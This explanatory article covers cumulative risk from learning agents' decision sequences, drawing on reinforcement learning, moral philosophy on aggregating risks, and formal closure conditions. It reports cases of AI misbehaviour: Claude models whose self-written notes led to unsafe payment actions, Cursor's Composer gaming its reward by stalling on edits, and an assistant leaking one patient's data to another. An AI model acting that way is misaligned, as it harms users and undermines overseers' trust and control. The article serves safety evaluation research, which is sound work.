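# Cumulative risk from sequences of decisions by learning agents

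## Learning agents, sequences of decisions and cumulative risk

A learning agent is a system that chooses a series of actions and changes its behaviour based on the results. Some recommendation engines are learning agents, and so are AI assistants that keep notes on their users. Cumulative risk is the chance or amount of harm from a whole sequence of an agent's decisions, rather than from any single decision.

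Evaluators of AI systems have mostly relied on single-decision evaluation, which means checking outputs one at a time, or averaging such checks, to see whether a given loan refusal was fair or a given answer was safe. An agent can pass every such check and still do harm through the combined pattern of its decisions, much as a doctor can write a series of prescriptions that are each defensible and leave a patient dependent on them.

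### States, actions, rewards and policies

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal of success. One example is an office assistant for a medical practice, a setting that *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) simulates to test AI agents. The assistant answers emails, books appointments and passes on requests for repeat prescriptions. Its *state* is the situation it faces at a given moment: the new message, the appointment book, the patient's record and any notes it has kept. An *action* is a reply, a booking or a forwarded request. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, such as one point whenever a receptionist accepts a draft reply unchanged. The *policy* is the rule, usually learned, by which the assistant chooses an action in each situation.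 An *episode* is one complete run of a task, such as a booking from first request to confirmation. The *trajectory* is the whole sequence of situations, actions and effects over a period, such as a year of messages, replies and their effects on patients and staff.

The standard mathematical model of such a sequence is the Markov decision process. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, define it by four parts: a set of states S; a set of actions A; a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; and a reward function R(s, a). The value of a state under a policy π is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on:

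V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · V(s′)

The sum runs over every possible next state s′, so the formula adds the reward for the present action to the average value of what follows. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. An optimal policy makes V as large as possible in every state. Designers can compute this policy directly if they know T and R; otherwise the agent has to estimate it by trying actions and observing the rewards.

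Nashed and colleagues illustrate the model with a power plant that can raise or lower its price and, when demand exceeds supply, cut off power to neighbourhoods. A price rise changes later demand, which changes the choices open to the plant at the next step. A classifier that scored each choice separately would not account for these effects.

The formula leaves out anything the reward function doesn't measure. If the medical assistant's reward comes from receptionists, it loses no reward when a patient gives up and stops writing. The model also assumes the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. This holds for the assistant only if its state includes its notes and everything else from the past that still matters. An assessor who reads the incoming email and the reply, but not the notes, has seen only part of the state.

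The vocabulary of reinforcement learning also loosely fits chatbots. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) treat the conversation so far as the state, the chatbot's reply as the action, the user's response as the transition, and signals such as a thumbs-up as the reward. They concede that language models are not exactly Markovian.

### What can change after release

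Discussions of AI agents often run together three arrangements that differ in what changes once the system is in use.

An agent with a fixed policy makes a sequence of decisions using a rule that never changes. Its developers train the system, freeze it and then deploy it. Its actions still vary with the situation, and its effects on the world still add up, but strictly speaking it is no longer a learning agent. In *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) thought that frozen agents would suit only tightly regulated, static environments, and so expected the applications with the most impact to keep learning. Chatbots have since brought frozen models into settings that are far from static, and developers have used memory to provide some of the adaptability these models lack.

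An agent with a fixed model and a growing memory keeps the same learned parameters, but it stores past exchanges or writes notes and reads them back later. The same email can therefore get a different reply in June than it would have in January. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an assistant that keeps notes on one diabetic patient's treatment and, when another diabetic patient asks about medication, copies the first patient's details into its answer. Their experiments compared agents with memory to the same model without it, and violations they could trace to memory generally rose as harmless material accumulated. The rise mostly persisted when they shuffled the past interactions, so the memory's contents mattered more than their order.

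In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told an agent to stop asking for confirmation during trivial coding chores, and the agent wrote its own note about the request. In later simulated tasks with high stakes, such as a change to a payment run, two Claude models with these notes took unsafe actions in 35% to 81% of episodes, compared with less than 1% without the notes. Nobody had retrained either model or tried to attack it.

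Developers can also update a policy after release, which changes its parameters. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor turned users' reactions into rewards and released a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made to code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not receive a penalty for code it did not write. Each question might have looked sensible to a reviewer, but the rate of edits was falling. The company noticed this through monitoring and corrected it by changing the reward.

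How long a test result remains accurate therefore depends on whether and how the agent learns after release. A pre-release test of a fixed policy still applies to that policy, though the conditions it operates in may have changed. For an agent with memory, a test that starts with an empty memory shows how the agent behaves on its first day of use. Any tested version of Composer might be replaced by that evening, so the company repeated its evaluations before each new release.

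### Three kinds of feedback

Feedback turns a list of decisions into a connected sequence. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a 2022 white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues divided feedback into three types: control, behavioural and exogenous. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues then applied these types to chatbots.

In control feedback, the action depends on the current state. A thermostat switches the furnace on or off as the temperature changes, but the rule it follows stays fixed. In the medical practice, the assistant sees that Tuesday is full and offers Wednesday.

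In behavioural feedback, an agent's experience changes its policy. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) extends the thermostat example to a "smart" model that analyses past temperatures and heats more aggressively in winter. Retraining the medical assistant on the replies that receptionists accepted would also be behavioural feedback. The new policy then produces the data for the next round of training, so retraining can reinforce an early quirk.

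Exogenous feedback passes through parts of the world that the system's specification leaves out. In a warmer house, people may dress differently and other appliances may use more power. A news recommender optimized for clicks may lead editors to write clickbait headlines, even though its designers treated the supply of articles as given. If the recommender then learns from those headlines, the result is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change the people or data that shape its later decisions.

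Whether an effect counts as exogenous depends partly on what the designers chose to model. Many advertising systems use contextual bandits, which learn which action earns the most reward but treat each new user visit as unaffected by earlier choices. The Berkeley white paper points out that such a system cannot plan to manipulate people over a long period, because its model contains no long-term influence to exploit. Any long-term influence the system does have is therefore also missing from the model, and someone has to look for it separately.

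Memory is hard to classify under this scheme. An agent's saved notes are formally part of the state, so an agent that consults them shows only control feedback. In practice, a note such as "do not ask for confirmation" changes the agent's behavior as a policy update would, but without the retraining that would normally prompt developers to test the system again.

### How risk builds up

Risk can build up over a trajectory when the agent repeats actions, when its later actions depend on earlier ones, or when the people affected or the agent itself changes.

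Repetition is the simplest, and arithmetic is enough to show its force. Suppose that each decision carries a 0.1% chance of harm and that the decisions are independent. The chance that 1,000 of them all pass without harm is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. That leaves a chance of about 63% that at least one does harm. For a probability p per decision and n decisions:

chance of at least one harm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

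If each decision independently has a one in 1,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% over 100 decisions and 99.3% over 5,000. To keep that risk to 1% over 1,000 decisions, the chance of failure per decision has to fall to about one in 100,000. By a common statistical rule of thumb, an assessor needs about 300,000 test decisions without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

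Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to AI agents working on long tasks. If the chance of failure per unit of work is constant, the chance of success declines exponentially with task length, and each agent has a half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. With a 0.1% chance of failure per decision, the half-life is about 693 decisions. The chance of having no failures falls to 80% after about 223 decisions, roughly a third of the half-life.

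Real errors are not independent, however, and correlation between them concentrates the same expected harm in fewer deployments. Suppose that one deployment in ten has a fault that causes harm in 1% of its decisions, and the other nine have none. The average is still 0.1% per decision, and the expected total is still one harmful decision per deployment over 1,000 decisions. But the chance that a deployment picked at random does any harm drops from 63% to about 10%, and each faulty one does harm ten times on average. When thousands of offices run the same model, they share its faults, so one flaw may appear in all of them at once.

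Evidence of such clustering comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do by running them repeatedly on the same tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Failing to finish a task need not harm anyone, but the pattern suggests that an agent that goes wrong once in a situation will tend to go wrong there again.

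Clustering can also mislead anyone who watches a failure rate over time. In the example above, almost every faulty deployment will have done some harm within 500 decisions. Among deployments with a clean record up to that point, the rate of harm is close to zero because almost all the faulty ones are no longer counted, not because any deployment has become safer. In 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate and concluded that an agent's chance of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao raises the same problem against this conclusion, proving that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same kind of curve when each task has its own constant rate, and even when the rate rises within each task.

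The error rate may also change as the sequence gets longer. In four preregistered experiments with two openly available reasoning models, Zhao asked for twice as many steps on an artificial task and compared accuracy on the opening steps that both versions shared. Average accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version in every experiment, and the longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. Short tests may therefore underestimate the rate of harm in longer ones, though the size of the effect on an artificial task is not a reliable guide to its size in office work.

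Dependence on earlier actions differs from repetition because no single decision need carry any risk of its own. Suppose a patient asks the medical assistant for the same painkiller three times in a month, and each request is within the limit for one prescription. A stateless check, which ignores the agent's earlier actions, passes all three, and the patient ends up with three times the intended supply. Similarly, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) note in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that details a person shares for separate tasks can reveal much more in combination. They add that dependence can also reduce risk, since a later response may correct an earlier mistake.

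Changes in the people affected are harder to observe. If patients find that the word "urgent" gets them an earlier appointment, more of them will use it, and the assistant's sorting will no longer reflect how urgent requests are, even if its policy never changes. Li and colleagues imagine someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the replies may make other explanations harder to consider. They offer this as an illustration, without evidence that it is common. They caution that a user who grows more isolated while using an assistant may be reacting to it, may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. People also seek advice in order to change, and studies of AI companions have found short-term reductions in loneliness. To show harm, an assessor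 has to name an adverse outcome and test whether using the system contributes to it.

The agent itself can change when its memory grows or its policy is updated. It then responds differently to the same request in the same outward circumstances, which distinguishes this route from dependence on earlier actions. Gradual change in the agent after approval is a form of drift, a term that also covers gradual change in the population a system serves. The four routes can combine. For example, an assistant whose notes have made it less cautious will repeat the less cautious action many times, with people who have meanwhile learned to rely on it.

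### From single decisions to trajectories

Researchers writing about reinforcement learning distinguished the ethics of single decisions from the ethics of sequences of decisions before AI assistants were in wide use. In 2021 Whittlestone and colleagues observed that most AI systems of the time supported identifiable decisions by people such as doctors, stockbrokers and lawyers, so a human could in principle step in at every decision. A system that manages a building's energy use might make hundreds of small adjustments in a short time, too many for anyone to review even afterwards. Designers could have the system switch itself off and alert someone when a reading crosses a threshold, but Whittlestone and colleagues left open whether that is adequate oversight. They also found that existing proposals on ethics and governance had not dealt with systems that keep learning while in use.

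In a Berkeley white paper of February 2022, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues argued that the main risks of ordinary machine learning lie in a model's outputs, while those of reinforcement learning begin with how the task is specified: what the system observes, what earns reward and how far ahead it plans. They proposed that developers keep a running record, called a Reward Report, of these design choices. They extended this concern to ordinary predictive models, since a company that keeps retraining a model on the results of its own decisions has built a sequential system.

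Nashed and colleagues explained in 2023 why research on algorithmic fairness and research on ethical decision-making had stayed apart. Work on algorithmic fairness grew out of machine learning and dealt mostly with predictive systems, which treat decisions independently. Researchers in that field defined fairness largely by comparing error rates or treatment between groups or similar individuals. Work on ethical decision-making grew out of planning and robotics, where researchers used Markov decision processes and studied whether an agent's behaviour followed a set of rules. Few researchers had tried to define fairness in terms that fit a Markov decision process, even though fairness researchers acknowledged that decisions about college admission, policing and hiring have long-term effects.

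Drawing on virtue ethics, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) proposed in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that assessors judge a policy by its dispositions, the relatively stable habits that persist when incentives, partners or contexts change. By then, learning agents were increasingly language models with memory and access to tools. Li and colleagues gave the name "trajectory neglect" to the tendency to underrate harms that depend on a history of use because catastrophes and single bad outputs are easier to see.

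Stewart made the most sweeping version of the case in *Ethical Non-Closure Under Agentification* (2026), arguing that an agent's trajectory can break the rules even when every action complies with them, so ethical assessment should focus mainly on the trajectory. The paper is a conceptual argument with illustrative cases and no new data. Stewart accepts that checks on single decisions may be enough for some systems, such as a spam filter that classifies each email without memory of the last one or any effect on its own later behaviour.

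## Moral arguments about series of permissible acts

Stewart's claim that a trajectory can break the rules even when every action complies with them raises an older question in moral philosophy, whether a series of permissible acts can be wrong. Sometimes it plainly can. In an example from Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), a bomb-disposal officer can make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but cutting both sets it off. Each cut is permissible only if the officer leaves the other wire alone. The medical assistant's three painkiller prescriptions are similar, since anyone who knew about the first two would refuse the third. A checker needs to know the history in such cases, but they pose no deep ethical puzzle.

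The puzzle concerns acts that do not affect one another. Under a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", if it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. The principle is hard to deny, and single-decision evaluation relies on it. An evaluator who approves a system because each of its outputs passed assumes that a set of acceptable outputs is itself acceptable.

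### Why a limit on risk fails

Deontologists hold that some kinds of act, such as punishing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would produce better results, and the absolutists among them allow no exceptions. But people seldom know for certain whether an act is of a forbidden kind. If absolutists forbid every act that might be, they forbid nearly everything, because any drive to the shops might kill a pedestrian. They could instead forbid only acts that are certain to be violations, but then the prohibition would almost never apply. The natural compromise is to treat an act as wrong if the chance of wronging someone exceeds a limit of, say, 5%.

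Jackson and Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), tested this compromise with a case about two skiers. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. The marksman's moral theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but never someone who is unaware of the danger they pose. Suppose that each skier has an independent 4% chance of being unaware. Each shot falls within the 5% limit, but the chance that at least one of the two skiers is innocent is

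1 − (1 − 0.04)² = 0.0784

or 7.84%. The marksman may therefore shoot either skier but not both, even though neither shot has any effect on the other. Philosophers call this the agglomeration problem.

Lowering the limit for each act only delays the problem. Huemer imagines courts that convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the limit, or 0.005% if the limit is 5%. If every conviction carried a 0.005% risk, the chance of at least one mistake would pass 5% at the 1,026th conviction, and a million convictions would punish about 50 innocent people.

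Applying the limit to the running total creates other difficulties. The standard of proof would have to rise with every trial. If each jury counted only its own past risks, a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty where a new jury needed 95%. If juries had to count one another's risks, soon nobody could be convicted. When thousands of offices run copies of one assistant, someone must likewise decide whether the risks taken in one office should make the copies in others more cautious.

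In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves a more general result about absolutist rules that judge an act solely by its own riskiness, however they measure it. No such rule can simultaneously give a verdict on every act, permit some risky acts, forbid some acts that are not certain to violate a constraint, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. The conflict arises because several permissible risks can add up to the same prospect as one forbidden risk. Lee-Stronach concludes that absolutists can avoid it by using other kinds of rule, including ones that compare an act with its alternatives. A stateless check with a fixed pass mark cannot avoid the conflict this way, so it approves, one at a time, actions that it would reject as a single request.

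### When one person bears every risk

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that the limit should apply to the risk of wronging each particular person, because constraints protect individuals. On this view, the marksman may shoot both skiers because neither faces more than a 4% risk of being wrongly shot. Criminal courts are also acceptable because the risk to any one person is small, even though the courts are almost certain to punish some innocent people each year.

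The person-by-person reply fails when the same person bears both risks. Two independent 4% risks give that person a 7.84% risk, and the original problem returns. Huemer suggests that this may seem less troubling because such cases are rarer than cases that spread risks over different people. For a regular user of one AI system, however, they are the normal case. Suppose that each answer has an independent 0.1% chance of wronging the user and that the limit is 5% per person. One person who asks 52 questions is then over the limit, although 52 people who ask one question each are all well within it. The person-by-person reply therefore implies that an assessor should add up the risk to each user over the whole period of use, and it does not support checking outputs one at a time.

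A limit on the risk to each person can also allow acts that kill or harm many people. Huemer describes a soldier who can end a just war in either of two ways, each of which would save many more lives than it took. The soldier can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. A limit of 10% per person forbids the shooting but allows the bombing, because each resident of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10%. Similarly, a company with ten million users could hold each user's risk to 0.1% and still expect to harm 10,000 people, so it would also need a limit on the total expected harm.

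### Judging each choice alone

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney defends a limit on risk against the objection that any particular figure is arbitrary. Suppose someone has tickets for a game but may have promised to spend the afternoon helping a friend paint a house. For an absolutist, the worst outcome is to break a promise. Painting when there was no promise is better, going to the game when there was no promise is better still, and keeping a promise is best. Once the probability of a promise reaches 50%, painting is at least as likely as going to the game to produce an outcome at or above each level of this ranking, and more likely for some levels. Going to the game then has no advantage, so the 50% limit follows from the theory itself. Tarsney concedes that 50% looks far too lenient for a judge who might punish an innocent person, and treats it as a minimum requirement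 that deontologists may tighten.

Tarsney then deals with agglomeration through Minimalism, the principle that the moral status of a series depends entirely on the status of the separate choices in it. On this view, the marksman may shoot both skiers because each shot is permissible, and the 7.84% figure is irrelevant. The rationale is that deontologists already refuse to trade off violations at different times. For example, they would forbid a lie today even if it were the only way to avoid telling five equally bad lies later.

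The awkward case is a marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney counts this as two choices made in one movement, provided that the marksman could have shot either skier alone. If the only options are to shoot both or neither, there is one choice, which carries a 7.84% risk and is forbidden. Whether the same shot is permissible thus depends on an option the marksman did not use. Tarsney accepts this as a drawback of the view.

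Minimalism gives AI developers a weaker philosophical defence of single-decision evaluation than it seems to. A company that releases an assistant chooses whether to release it, not what each of its million replies will be, so it is like the marksman who must shoot both skiers or neither. Even on Tarsney's view, then, the risk of the whole deployment bears on that one choice. If a person approved every reply, the choices would be separate again, but Whittlestone and colleagues had already noted that some systems act too often for anyone to review every action.

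Tarsney also shows how hard it is for absolutists to permit small risks of killing without permitting much larger ones. Suppose a person may take a 1% risk of killing someone innocent to save ten others. It then seems that a thousand people may each do so, that one person may do so a thousand times over a lifetime, and that this person may take all thousand risks at once by pressing a single button. The chance of killing at least one innocent person is then about 99.996%, and the expected number of deaths is ten. A few more steps lead to the conclusion that one may kill ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000, which absolutists reject.

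One way to limit the total risk from a series of permissible acts is to give each agent what Tarsney calls a "moral risk budget" for life. Tarsney finds this implausible, since it would give two people in the same emergency different duties merely because one had taken more risks in the past. The objection is weaker against a violation budget for software, which is a stated limit on how many breaches, or how much harm, an operator will tolerate over a period. This budget is meant to cap people's exposure, and software has no moral standing to lose. But it can still be unfair to users. Under a monthly budget, for example, a patient who writes on the 30th may be refused something that another patient received on the 1st.

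### The repetition argument

The difficulty extends beyond absolutism. In *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, Dougherty (2013) argues that two judgements many people share are inconsistent. The first is that it is wrong to cure any number of headaches rather than save someone's life. The second is that it is permissible to expose someone to a tiny risk of death for that person's own small benefit, such as by driving a friend to the airport to spare them the subway.

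Suppose someone has swallowed poison and a rescuer can bring only one of two antidotes. One is certain to save the victim but leaves a headache. The other also cures the headache, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. If tiny risks are acceptable, the rescuer may bring the risky antidote, and may do the same for any number of later victims. In a long enough series, it is nearly certain that about one victim in every billion will die while the rest are spared a headache. If it is permissible to make that result nearly certain, it is permissible to bring it about. The rescuer may therefore cure 999,999,999 headaches rather than save a life, which contradicts the judgement about headaches.

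The most disputed step is from one delivery to any number of them. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when we take it a very large number of times. Dougherty thinks this is a mistake when the risks are independent. Someone who wonders on Tuesday whether the gas is still on has only that day's risk and convenience to compare, whatever happened last week. If a lifetime of such risks is not worth a lifetime of such conveniences, then Tuesday's risk is not worth taking either.

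Dougherty accepts that permission does not carry over when one act raises the risk of the next. For example, a small lifeboat might have a one-in-100-million chance of sinking with one child aboard, and that chance might double with each additional child. If the highest acceptable risk is one in 30 million, two children may board but a third may not. The same can be true of learning agents. When an assistant's notes make it less cautious, each note raises the risk of later actions, so an argument that its first action was acceptable does not show that its hundredth is.

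In *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks* (2017), Kirkpatrick traces the error to an ambiguity in the scope of "may". "You may bring the antidote to any sequence of people" could mean that each delivery is permissible on its own, or that it is permissible to make all of the deliveries. The first reading does not entail the second, which Dougherty's argument requires. Kirkpatrick compares the case to firing a gun that has a one-in-four chance of seriously harming its target. Firing at two people raises the chance of causing serious harm from 25% to almost 44%.

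Kirkpatrick's distinction implies that a series of permissible acts is not automatically permissible as a whole, but it does not settle whether the whole series is wrong. Dougherty can still reply that independent deliveries are no worse for being considered together. If the series is wrong, the rescuer has no obvious place to stop, because no particular delivery is the wrong one. The distinction matters in practice for AI systems because a stateless check can enforce a rule about each action, but enforcing a rule against performing all of them together requires a record of what the agent has already done.

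### Before and after the event

Another reply depends on whether one assesses the risks before or after the outcome is known. Beforehand, the risky antidote is in the interest of every victim, including the one who will die, but afterwards one person is dead and the others have only avoided headaches. If only the prospects beforehand count, the rescuer may repeat the risk indefinitely.

Dougherty tests this view with a giant roulette wheel that distributes antidotes at random to a billion poisoned people. The operator can make either a billion vials of an antidote that saves lives but leaves headaches, or one fewer vial of an antidote that also cures the headaches. Before the wheel is spun, the second option is in everyone's interest, since each person has only a one-in-a-billion chance of getting no antidote. Yet choosing it seems wrong, because someone is certain to die.

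Judging acts only by what happens afterwards has the opposite fault, since it would condemn ordinary driving. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) examines how contractualists, who look for principles that can be justified to each person affected, try to avoid adding up harms and benefits across people. Fried concludes that many of their principles in effect add them up anyway, and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to everyday risks.

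In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar tries to combine the two perspectives by considering prospects both before and after the event. Lazar starts with cases that involve no risk and asks what people would have to give up for one another. Anyone would have a duty to put up with a headache to save a stranger's life, so people with headaches have no claim that competes with a dying person's, however many of them there are. Nobody has a duty to give up their legs to save a stranger, so people who would lose their legs do have competing claims, and enough of these may outweigh a life. Lazar aims to show that a life outweighs any number of headaches, but that one may still cure many headaches rather than avert a sufficiently small risk of death, and may keep making that choice while knowing that someone will eventually die.

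The after-the-event part is in dispute. Steuwer argues that theories based on the claims people have after the event face a dilemma and are far from well defined. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, thinks the before-the-event view suits only some kinds of case.

A regular user of an assistant can often avoid this dispute, because the same person receives the benefits and bears the risks. Someone might reasonably accept a small daily risk for a small daily convenience, as drivers do. That judgement depends on the odds staying roughly the same. If the agent changes, the user's acceptance on the first day does not justify the risk a year later.

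### Harm in steps too small to notice

Parfit also considered harm that is certain but arrives in imperceptible steps. In *Reasons and Persons*, a thousand torturers each have one victim and turn a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on every machine. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit called them the harmless torturers and held that they still act wrongly, because an act that does no noticeable harm alone can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people.

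Parfit's harmless torturers resemble many separate systems that each slightly affect the same people. A single assistant that affects one user over a thousand conversations is closer to the original arrangement, in which one torturer makes every turn of the switch. Hardly anyone would excuse that torturer just because each turn was too small to feel. Responsibility for a single system's accumulated effects therefore doesn't depend on Parfit's more contested claim about sets of acts by different people.

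The philosopher Shelly Kagan doubts that such steps are harmless. In a column on Kagan's article, Abraham notes that the article identifies a class of collective acts that have an effect only once enough people take part. Kagan argues that apparently imperceptible harms also work this way, because if a series of turns ends in agony, some turn must make a difference the victim could report. Each turn therefore has some chance of being that one. Whether Kagan or Parfit is right, a reviewer who compares each conversation only with the one before it may miss a harm that would be obvious if they compared the thousandth with the first.

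### The consequentialist answer

Kagan's argument is part of a consequentialist answer to the whole problem. Consequentialists assess an act by its expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They don't treat a risk as permissible just because it falls below some limit, so a series of small risks can't be justified that way.

Huemer recommends a version that less absolute deontologists can accept. If a certain violation gives a reason of weight W against an act, a probability p of that violation gives a reason of weight p × W. If killing an innocent skier has a weight of 100, a 4% risk of killing one has a weight of 4, so a shot that does 5 units of good is justified. Two such shots do 10 units of good against a weight of 8, so the pair is justified too. If each shot did only 3 units of good, each would be wrong, and so would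 the pair. The verdict on the pair matches the verdict on each shot, at least when the benefits and risks are independent. However, this version allows a large enough benefit to outweigh any constraint, which absolutists will not accept.

When an earlier act affects later ones, consequentialists can say that the assessment of the earlier act was incomplete because it left out those effects. Suppose an assistant saves a note telling itself not to ask for confirmation before making payments. The expected harm from later unconfirmed payments already counts against saving the note. If that expected harm is great enough, saving the note was wrong, and the harm that followed did not come from a series of permissible acts.

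This is a good answer to the philosophical puzzle, but it is little help to an evaluator who reads one output at a time. To apply it, the evaluator would have to predict what the note will lead to, including the agent's own later behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general difficulty of predicting distant effects, which philosophers call cluelessness. It reports a partial remedy, which is that the results of using a decision procedure repeatedly may be easier to predict than those of using it once. Developers who cannot trace the consequences of one reply may still be able to measure how a policy performs over thousands of episodes.

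### Dispositions in place of acts

Ghasemi and Crowley also focus on the policy rather than the individual act, but for different reasons. They argue that fixed rules work poorly in ambiguous or changing conditions, and that a single reward number can hide conflicts between values. They propose testing a disposition such as honesty by changing the agent's partners or incentives and measuring how much of the honest behaviour remains.

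For training, Ghasemi and Crowley point to earlier work that used a "virtue prior", a template for how often a virtuous agent would choose each action. The training method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward when its choices depart from the template. In a simple game inspired by *Papers, Please*, a heavier penalty led the agent to choose the virtuous action more often. The game had only one agent, and Ghasemi and Crowley present a research agenda without experiments of their own.

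An assessor who judges dispositions does not have to find the one wrong act in a series, and may also notice problems earlier. In the simulations by Liang and colleagues, for example, testing whether the agents stayed cautious could have revealed the problem with their notes before any payment went wrong.

But a stable disposition can still do cumulative harm. The medical assistant that passes on all three painkiller requests, for example, is consistent. Assessors therefore need to estimate what a disposition leads to over time, as well as whether it lasts.

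### Catastrophe by accumulation

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies the idea of accumulation to whole societies. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Writers on AI have usually pictured a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system acting against humanity, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis. In the contrasting accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Greenhouse gases are comparable because each emission seems minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly.

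In the proposed mechanism, harms interact as well as add up. A disturbance in one system spreads to others that depend on it, their failures put more strain on the rest, and beyond some threshold a small shock can cause an abrupt change. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulative AI systems have polluted public debate, attackers exploit insecure household devices, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem leaves society less able to deal with the others.

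This is closer to Dougherty's lifeboat than to the independent antidotes, because each disruption increases the danger from the next. It also supports a firmer answer to Huemer's question about whether to count risks that other agents have taken. One jury's past mistakes do not make another jury's verdict less reliable. But if Kasirzadeh is right, what other developers have already done affects how much damage a new system will cause, so a developer who assesses that system in isolation will underestimate its risk.

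The scenario is a thought experiment and gives no estimate of how likely such a collapse is. Societies also repair damage, and Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes partial recoveries along a worsening trend. The argument depends on harm building up faster than people can repair it, which the scenario assumes but does not show.

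## Formal results on when decision-by-decision checks are enough

The philosophers' examples show that permissible acts can add up to a wrong. An evaluator also needs to know when this can happen and what to record to prevent it. Stewart uses the mathematical idea of closure. A set is closed under an operation if applying the operation to members of the set always gives another member. The whole numbers are closed under addition, because the sum of two whole numbers is always a whole number, but not under division, because 3 divided by 2 is not a whole number. Evaluating decisions one at a time assumes that acceptable actions are closed under sequence, meaning that any sequence of acceptable actions is also acceptable.

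"Ethical non-closure" is Stewart's name for the failure of that assumption. Let C(a) be true when action a passes its check, and let V be true when a whole trajectory violates a requirement, such as a ban on systematic discrimination. (V stands for violation here, not for the value of a state.) A system exhibits ethical non-closure if there is at least one trajectory a₁, a₂, …, aₙ for which

C(a₁), C(a₂), …, C(aₙ) are all true, and V(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) is also true

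The medical assistant's three painkiller requests fit this definition. One such trajectory, however unlikely, is enough for an agent to exhibit non-closure, so the definition does not measure risk. The same agent can also exhibit non-closure under one check but not under a better one.

Stewart adds that in these cases no rule for combining the verdicts on single actions can give the right verdict on the trajectory. For example, the three requests from one patient and three requests from three different patients both produce the verdicts pass, pass, pass, but only one of the sequences does harm. A rule that used only the verdicts would have to treat the two sequences alike.

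### Three conditions for closure

When would passes on every action guarantee that the trajectory complies? Stewart proposes three conditions.

*Auditor observability* holds if an auditor can tell whether an action complies using only what is visible at the time, without access to anything the system has stored from earlier interactions. An assistant's private notes break this condition. Auditor observability differs from the Markov property because the notes can be part of the agent's present state and still be hidden from the auditor.

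*Decomposability* holds if the list of verdicts determines whether the trajectory complies, regardless of the actions or their order. Stewart's counterexample is a recommender whose user might be radicalised by seeing item A and then item B, but not by seeing B first.

*Monotonicity* holds if adding a compliant action to a compliant trajectory always leaves it compliant.

Checks on actions suffice under monotonicity alone, whereas Stewart suggests that they may suffice when all three conditions hold. An agent that has not yet acted has violated nothing, and adding an action that passes to a compliant trajectory gives a longer compliant trajectory. By induction, the trajectory complies after any number of passing actions. The induction does not use observability, but the auditor still needs it to judge each action correctly.

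This result is of limited use to an assessor because monotonicity and closure are equivalent for trajectories in which every action has passed. Anyone who could establish monotonicity would already have the guarantee they wanted. The result does narrow the search, since instead of examining every possible trajectory, an assessor can look for one approved action that turns a compliant history into a violating one, as the second painkiller prescription does.

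Neither of the other conditions is sufficient. Suppose a medical practice allows its assistant to send 500 messages a day. Anyone can tell from the verdicts alone whether a day complies, by counting the approvals, but 501 approved messages still break the limit. An auditor's ability to see everything is not enough either, as Stewart's hiring example illustrates.

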